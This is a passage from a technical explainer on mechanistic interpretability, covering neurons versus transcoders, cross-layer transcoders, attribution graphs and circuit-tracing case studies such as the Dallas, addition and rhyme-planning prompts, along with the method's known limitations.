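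They then revisited the 2025 comparison, keeping the strongest few dozen poles in each layer. The raw neurons again did worse than transcoders. But after the researchers added a trained linear map to each layer's output, neurons preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Some of what transcoders reconstruct must therefore have little effect on predictions. The map was trained partly to match the model's predictions, which gives the neurons an advantage over any transcoder trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

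The researchers measured readability by how easily one unit's activations could be told apart from those of others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the full range. Transcoders were also much better at finding specific two-word phrases. For 1,500 such phrases, the strongest example of the best-matching latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the strongest example of the best-matching neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, which a transcoder recombined into latents specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such latents.

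### Facts and definitions

Part of this dispute depends on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap look at outputs, and report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could pass this test while contributing unrelated concepts on different prompts, so the figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90% or with the scores from 2023.

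An experiment could test whether grouping "iy" with "do it yourself" is arbitrary, though it couldn't decide whether they are one job or two. As Cammarata describes it, if a network packs unrelated things together wherever they don't interfere, many different packings would work almost equally well, so separate training runs should often group different things. If neurons instead grow by generalizing, the things they group should be related in every run.

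Other factual questions are how many weak activations a model needs, whether dense models are as readable as mixtures of experts, and whether descriptions hold up on unusual text. Cammarata says the two kinds of model seem roughly similar, which is hard to reconcile with what Herbst and colleagues found. inneratom-ai plan to test his 90% estimate directly. Their result will depend on how they define a job, so a useful test would also measure how well the labels predict activations at different strengths.

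### Consequences for the three tools

If neurons are readable enough, circuit tracing could use them directly. Researchers would not have to train transcoders or allow for their errors, and every unit in the graph would belong to the original model. The graphs could be large, however. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits already contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping neurons automatically.

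If MLP neurons didn't need to be decomposed, SAEs would lose much of their purpose inside MLP layers, but they would still be useful in the residual stream, because its coordinates have no special status. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

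In practice, neurons have the advantage of needing no training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steer models about as well as trained methods.

Activation patching would change least, since it works on any component. Researchers who patched a single pole would have a better idea of what they had changed, but other components could still compensate.

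If neurons can be interpreted only when they are strongly active, a neuron circuit may miss computations that many weak activations carry out together. Transcoders might then be worth using, especially in early layers and for narrow concepts such as particular phrases. Researchers would still have to show that the latents that don't copy neurons reappear across training runs and affect the model's output.

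Even if every unit were readable, the connections between units could still be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that perfect features would still have to pass information through the narrow residual stream. This can create strong connections between units that are never active together, and a researcher reading the weights could mistake these connections for part of a circuit.

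## Circuit tracing: from a replacement model to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing adds the connections between active latents. A list of the latents active on the Dallas prompt might include "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", but it would not show whether "Dallas" activates "Texas" or whether both respond separately to the same word.

### Why SAE latents come without connections

Suppose one SAE reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and another reads it afterwards. To find out how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second, a researcher has to follow the signal through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

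No single number describes how a latent affects a ReLU neuron, because the effect depends on the rest of the input. Suppose the neuron's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + c - 2)$, where $a$ comes from the latent and $c$ from everything else in the residual stream. If $c$ is 3, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to 2, but if $c$ is 0, the same change leaves the output at 0.

Patching measures the connection between two latents on one input at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which patching shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. This result would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

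### How a transcoder supplies them

A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The loss differs from an SAE's only in its target, which is the layer's output instead of the activation the encoder received. But this changes what lies between one latent and the next. The nonlinear step now happens inside each latent, so a latent in one layer reaches a latent in a later layer by simple addition. Latent $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. A later latent $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector $e_j$, which is one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. Leaving aside rescaling and attention, $i$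 therefore contributes this much to the input of $j$:

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor changes with the prompt, but the second is fixed after training, so it describes the direct connection between the two latents on any input.

The same arithmetic works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues took a latent from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small and computed the dot product of its encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. They found this without reading any text that activated the latent.

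Transcoder latents do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. The samples are too small to show that transcoder latents are easier to interpret.

### Latents that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same information tends to appear in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" this way and found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with latents in the first layer, because each of its latents writes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

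If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ is the true output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains the directions that layer $k$'s latents write to layer $\ell$. So the reconstruction at layer 3 is a sum of contributions from the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3. Training fits all the layers together:

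$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is all of a latent's output directions joined into one vector. Multiplying by its length serves the same purpose as fixing the length of the directions in an SAE. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off. A strongly active latent therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes closer to counting active latents than an L1 penalty does.

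Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the model takes. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this, so it misrepresents the original model if that is how the model works.

### From one prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in seven steps:

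1. Substitute the latents. They exchange every MLP layer for the CLT's reconstruction and keep the attention layers. This is the replacement model. Left to run by itself, it often predicts a different next token from the original.
2. Add error terms. At each layer and position, they record the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction on this prompt, and add it back as a constant.
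3. Freeze attention patterns and normalisation. They hold the attention weights, and the numbers by which the model divides to rescale the stream, at the values the original model computed on this prompt.
4. Compute the edges between latents, tokens, error terms and output logits.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
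7. Change some of the groups in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the researchers have what they call a local replacement model, which has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model on this prompt. This match isn't evidence that the account is right, because the error terms would guarantee it however bad the CLT was. The error terms are included so that the graph starts from the right values and shows how much of the computation the latents miss. An error term has no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one.

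Freezing makes everything between latents linear. An attention head normally computes its weights nonlinearly, but with the weights fixed it only copies and transforms information. The graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the heads moved it.

#### Computing an edge

An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

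$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ accounts for all linear routes from the source's position to the target's, both directly along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. A single backward pass from the target gives the edges from all earlier nodes.

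Here is an invented example for a "say Austin" latent at the last token, which becomes active if its input exceeds 1.5:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" latent | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" latent | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Say a person's name" latent | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error term | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total input | | | 2.8 |

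The edges add up to the latent's whole input. Since 2.8 is above the threshold, JumpReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 2.8.

An edge's weight does not always equal the effect of removing its source. Without "say a capital", the input would be 1.6 and the activation would fall by 1.2, which equals the edge's weight. Without "Texas", the input would be 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall by 2.8 to zero even though the edge's weight is 2.0.

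#### Pruning

About a hundred or more latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues convert each node's incoming edges into shares of the total, ignoring their signs. In the example, the sizes of the edges add up to 4.2, so "Texas" has a share of 2.0/4.2, or 0.48, and "Dallas" has 0.07.

"Dallas" also acts through "Texas". If it supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", the indirect path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.29, and the two routes together give "Dallas" an influence of 0.36. With all the shares in a matrix $N$, the sum over paths of every length is

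$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output logits and keep the highest-ranked ones. This usually removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The size of the remaining graph depends heavily on the cut-off they choose. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a strict cut-off left 27 nodes and a lenient one left 236.

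#### Grouping and testing

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers combine latents that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered here and all three had positive edges to the same later latents. The same grouping might not make sense on another prompt, such as one about digital cameras.

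Grouping latents depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Their group for "Michael Jordan" includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

The researchers run the final tests on the original model, usually by setting each latent in a group to the negative of its normal value, a stronger change than switching it off. A cross-layer latent writes to many layers, so they choose a range of layers for the change. Within that range, they hold the MLP outputs at their recorded values plus the change, and let the later MLP layers respond.

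Some of these tests cannot fail, because latents inside the chosen range can respond only through the direct linear connections and so must change as the direct edges predict. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

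### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, two paths meet near the output. On one, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents. On the other, "capital" latents activate "say a capital" latents. The "Texas" and "say a capital" latents then both make "Austin" more likely, partly through a group labelled "say Austin".

A single label can cover latents that respond to different inputs. In the "capital" group, some latents respond to the exact English word, one responds to Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian words for a capital, and another is active in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because they all seem to represent the same idea on this prompt.

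The graph also has a shortcut, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". It might come from a remembered association between the two cities, but this is hard to tell because a CLT can hide intermediate steps. An early "Dallas" latent could write directly to a late layer something that the original model works out by way of Texas. The graph would then show a shortcut that doesn't exist in the original model.

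The interventions support the longer route. Haiku named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" latents, and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed the "say a capital" latents. For the swap that produced "Sacramento", they took the "California" latents from the graph for the Oakland prompt, which had the same shape but with "California" in place of "Texas".

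Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*. They multiplied the "Texas" latents by −4 and set the "California" latents to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin", originally the most likely answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely at 30%.

So a representation of the state can determine which capital both models name. The swap does not show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because latents at ten times their usual strength could probably override even a large shortcut.

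### 36 + 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew shows several calculations running side by side, whereas a pupil would add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens.

One path computes the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" latent, which feeds latents for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer. For example, a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeds one for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the estimate determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

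These latents are unusually easy to label. The researchers recorded each one's activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid. A latent for one of the two numbers shows up as a stripe across the grid, a latent for a particular sum as a diagonal, and a latent for last digits as a regular pattern of dots. For this kind of problem, the plot describes the latent's behaviour completely.

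#### Why the model needs a lookup table

A latent cannot recognise a sum in one step. Its input is a weighted sum, so it has the form $f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$, with one part from each number. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a latent should be active whenever the numbers add up to 5. Then both terms on the left must be above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The latent would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

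A latent can detect one particular pair, though, if its threshold is high enough that it activates only when both numbers match. Later latents can then combine all the pairs that give the same result. The "_6 + _9" latent is one of these pair-detecting latents, which together work like a memorised addition table. The argument also applies to ordinary neurons, so the intermediate step is not just a peculiarity of the CLT.

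#### Suppressing the 6

Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Haiku then answered "98" with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 9" gave "91", rather than the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The more dependable result is that damaging one path left the other working. Suppressing the latents for the rough sizes of the two numbers likewise left the last-digit path intact.

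A better test of the lookup latent uses text that doesn't look like an addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" latent active in a list of references, just before the year in "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the latent with the one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This time the new digit was the one expected from the label.

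The graph also doesn't match Haiku's own explanation. When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same parallel paths as before.

### One output on one prompt

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced one output on one prompt. Its edges describe the replacement model. Its latents, error terms and attention weights all come from that prompt, so a researcher would need a new graph for a different prompt, such as 47 + 38. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into a single account of a task.

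The direct weight between two transcoder latents is the same on every prompt, so a researcher could try to read the weights as a general wiring diagram of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a "say a game name" latent in a small 18-layer model, many of its strongest connections went to latents with no obvious relation to games. They blame interference, the accidental connections between latents that are never active together.

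Their remedy is to multiply the direct weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}$$

This value is zero for two latents that are never active together. With this adjustment, many more of the game latent's top connections made sense. But a connection with a tiny weight can rank highly just because its two latents are often active together, so the list partly reflects which topics appear in the same texts.

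Looking at a narrow subject worked better. When the researchers kept only latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections were interpretable. The connections also followed the same pattern as the graph for 36 + 59, from single numbers to lookup entries to sums. This is some evidence that the graph reflects how Haiku adds small numbers in general.

### Tracing circuits in open models

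Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic does not release its weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced the free library that Hanna and colleagues describe, which works on open models. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes the graph, prunes it and lets the user change latents and rerun the model. By default it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. A version on the Neuronpedia website needs no programming, and Gemma 2 2B runs on a free online GPU.

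Hanna and colleagues also used the library on a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Gemma's graph had separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish latents, the model continued in English, still about basketball.

The library does not train transcoders, which is the step that needs the most computing resources. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each layer's latents have a separate output matrix for that layer and for every later one. A CLT for a 16-layer model therefore has 136 output matrices, compared with 16 for separate transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training CLTs and describes its use on Llama 3.2 1B. With about a million latents and 300 million tokens of text, training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The stored activations took up about 4 terabytes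 after compression, down from 20.

Most larger open models have only per-layer transcoders. The *circuit-tracer* package page lists them for Google's Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters, along with a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied CLTs to GPT-2 small on the task of completing a range of years with a later year. The CLTs had relevant, readable latents, including some that unexpectedly tracked whether a number was odd or even.

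The tools have also begun to show how attention patterns form, which graphs with frozen attention leave out. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia can now draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own sparse units. For each unit, the site lists the pairs of latents that made it attend from one position to another.

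### Graphs that begin with a picture

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. A separate image encoder turns each picture into 256 image tokens, which the language model processes together with the words. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP layers on a mixture of text and captioned pictures, and allowed 48 active latents per token. The graph starts from the image tokens, so it doesn't cover what happens inside the encoder.

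Labelling latents is harder for images than for text, because people can't read image tokens. The researchers looked at the pictures that activated each latent most, and used the encoder's attention maps to estimate which part of a picture each image token came from. The maps sometimes highlighted the wrong region or nothing useful. For a picture of a sea otter, collecting 30 more sea otter pictures made the latents much easier to label.

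In the counterpart to the Dallas experiment, the model received the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, and again with a picture of Earth. Suppressing the visual Mars latents in the first case and activating the Earth latents from the second switched the later latents to those for Earth and changed the answer to Earth. In another graph, the picture of Mars activated latents for space shuttles, though no shuttle appeared in the picture or the text.

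These results provide weaker evidence about the original model than the Haiku experiments do, because Yang and colleagues intervened on a version with transcoders in place of the MLP layers. A successful swap confirms that the graph describes this modified model, but not necessarily the original. They also judged the effects by inspection, without a numerical score.

Computing one of these graphs takes 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and collecting the examples needed to label its roughly 1,000 latents takes another 20 GPU-hours. Many of those latents are near-duplicates, which a cross-layer transcoder might merge. For arithmetic problems shown as images, such as "1 + 2", the researchers found latents for a visual "3" in the middle layers. They could not easily tell whether such latents help calculate the answer or only represent it once the model has it.

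## How well attribution graphs match the model

An attribution graph explains the original model only if the replacement model reaches its answers the same way. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require already knowing how the original works. Ameisen and colleagues instead tested several properties that should hold if the two models match, mainly on a small 18-layer research model rather than on Haiku.

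### What the 2025 measurements tested

One measure is how often the replacement model, run without error terms, predicts the same next token as the original. With 10 million latents, it matched the 18-layer model's top token on about 50% of test prompts. The prompts were passages of ordinary text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score. The test is also severe because a mistake in one layer changes the input to every later layer.

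Reconstruction error is a more lenient measure because the latents receive the original model's true activations at every layer, so mistakes do not build up. The error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, so Haiku's 30 million latents miss roughly a fifth of its MLP layers' output. The 50% match does not apply to Haiku, whose replacement model could well do worse given this higher error.

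To test the edges of the graphs, which neither number measures, the researchers ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the later latents changed in the original model. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' influence scores, so a strong connection in a graph usually means a strong effect in the model. But influence scores ignore signs, so this result does not show that the graphs are right about which latents activate others and which suppress them.

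In the broadest test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which includes the error terms, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After that they diverged, more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling is the cause. The original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which limits how much a change can grow, while the replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the change. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than a claim about a latent's effect ten layers later.

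Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas and addition prompts are among the successes, but even for these, the published diagrams cover only a small part of the computation.

### Why an exact match proves little

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model exactly matches the original model on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism. Even a transcoder that needs no error terms may compute its output differently from the original model.

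*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that reproduces a model's output by a different mechanism. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, handling each number separately. One input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5% of the transcoder's training data. Because one active latent is sparser than three, the transcoder learned a latent that detects this input and produces the whole answer, which nothing in the original model does.

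In a simplified version, the latent is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $z$ to each of the first three outputs.

| First three inputs | Original model | Memorised latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The match is perfect on the repeated input, but a graph for that input would show every output depending on all three numbers, when each depends on only one. The difference appears only when someone changes an input, so perturbation tests are more informative than the match in output.

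As a remedy, Olah suggests penalising the transcoder during training if it responds to small changes differently from the MLP layer. In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent. He doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition probably adds many small responses that are not worth copying.

### What the graphs leave out

#### Attention

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has direct edges from "Sally" latents to the output, so the model evidently copied the name from earlier in the prompt. The graph does not show why the attention heads attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found the same limitation with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but does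 not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to fill this gap. Before a head assigns its weights, it computes a score for each pair of positions. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending and $x_k$ the stream at the position it might attend to, the score is

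$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)}\, z_j^{(k)} \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix for that head. The right-hand side replaces each stream with a sum of SAE latents and multiplies out, leaving aside some terms for constants and SAE errors. The score thus becomes a sum over pairs of latents, one from each position, and researchers can list the pairs that contributed most.

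For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied the name responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. The "Sally" position therefore had to contain the information that Sally was an aunt, which other heads had put there by attending from a first name to the title before it. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from what the copying heads read at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts. They made this change in 3–10% of the model's heads, and think it took so many because later heads compensate.

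On the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant attention heads attended more to positions with active "correct answer" latents. Turning those latents down on option B and up on another option shifted the model's answer. The researchers could not fully trace how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other positions.

The method can also correct a plausible guess about how the model works. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of that. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No".

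This extra information comes with drawbacks. If 100 latents are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs of latents. A high score also does not fully explain a high attention weight, because positions compete for attention, so the researchers have to look for important suppressing effects by hand. To find out which heads carry an edge, they used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. This makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may hold only for one prompt.

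#### Error nodes

Error nodes can hide the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, with the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine what had activated the refusal latents. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

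Errors also accumulate along a path. If a fifth of each node's input comes from error nodes, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence is traceable two steps back. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", latents and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output was traceable to the words of the prompt. With per-layer transcoders, whose paths are longer, the figures were 78% and 37%. Larger dictionaries helped too, with diminishing returns.

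#### Inactive latents

Sometimes a model gives an answer because a latent is off. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default when somebody asks it a question, and latents for familiar people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are off. An ordinary attribution graph omits them because it contains only active latents.

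Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including latents active on either set. This works when the researcher can think of a suitable comparison. Without one, the researcher must choose from tens of millions of inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for latents that would become active after a single ablation, but they had not tried this.

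#### Collapsed chains

Cross-layer latents can skip steps, as with the Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other in one graph and disappeared from another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network whose steps the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and must report whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. One layer makes the two comparisons:

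$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The next layer combines them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder perfectly reproduced the outputs of both layers of a network without activating any latents in the later layer. Its early latents formed a lookup table that detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show the network's two-step computation as a single step.

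The training loss favors this shortcut because extra output directions add less to the penalty than extra latents do. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The penalty depends on the length of the two vectors joined together, which is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If two separate latents each wrote one of these vectors, their lengths would add up to 2, so leaving out the later latent lowers the penalty.

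The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active latents in its earliest layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from the two earliest layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while those from per-layer transcoders were spread evenly across layers. Different groups trained the two Gemma transcoders, so other differences in training may have contributed to this result. Early latents could also legitimately contribute more, because cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge latents that repeat across layers.

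A reader of the blog version suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1, where a lookup table should fail. This would show whether the missing step leads to wrong predictions. A useful precaution is to build a second graph with per-layer transcoders and be suspicious of any shortcut that appears in only one graph.

### When an intervention cannot fail

Within the chosen range of layers, an intervention will always confirm the graph's direct edges. Suppose a graph contains the edge A → B, and a researcher suppresses A. If B lies within the range, it will fall by the predicted amount even if the original model has no mechanism linking A to B.

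The informative results would be later falls in C and in the probability of "Austin", because the original model's own MLP layers have to produce those effects. Some of the 0.72 correlation is probably built in, because the researchers held MLP outputs fixed over a few layers after each ablated latent.

Two other choices made these tests easier to pass. For each group of latents, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. They also often had to set latents to negative values to change the answer, which they attribute to each group capturing only part of a mechanism. Because the tests hold attention fixed, they cannot reveal any effect a latent has by changing where heads attend.

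An intervention is more convincing if it changes something far from where the researcher intervened, in a way that few other accounts would predict, as in the study of rhyme in the Haiku model.

### Rhyme planning as a test case

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token before the second line, although the researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme on reaching the end of that line. At the newline, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

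They tested this by intervening at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activating a "green" latent from another poem. This changed the final word only when done at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" latents are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere would be expected to do little. The failure of the "green" latent at other positions is more informative.

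The "rabbit" latents also appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they activated latents for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Haiku changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In a separate test on 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One of the lines printed as a success ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses. An intervention at one token that grammatically rewrites a whole line is hard to explain as an artefact of the method.

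This is strong evidence that Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but weaker evidence about how often it does so. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or Haiku may not have planned.

#### Other models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

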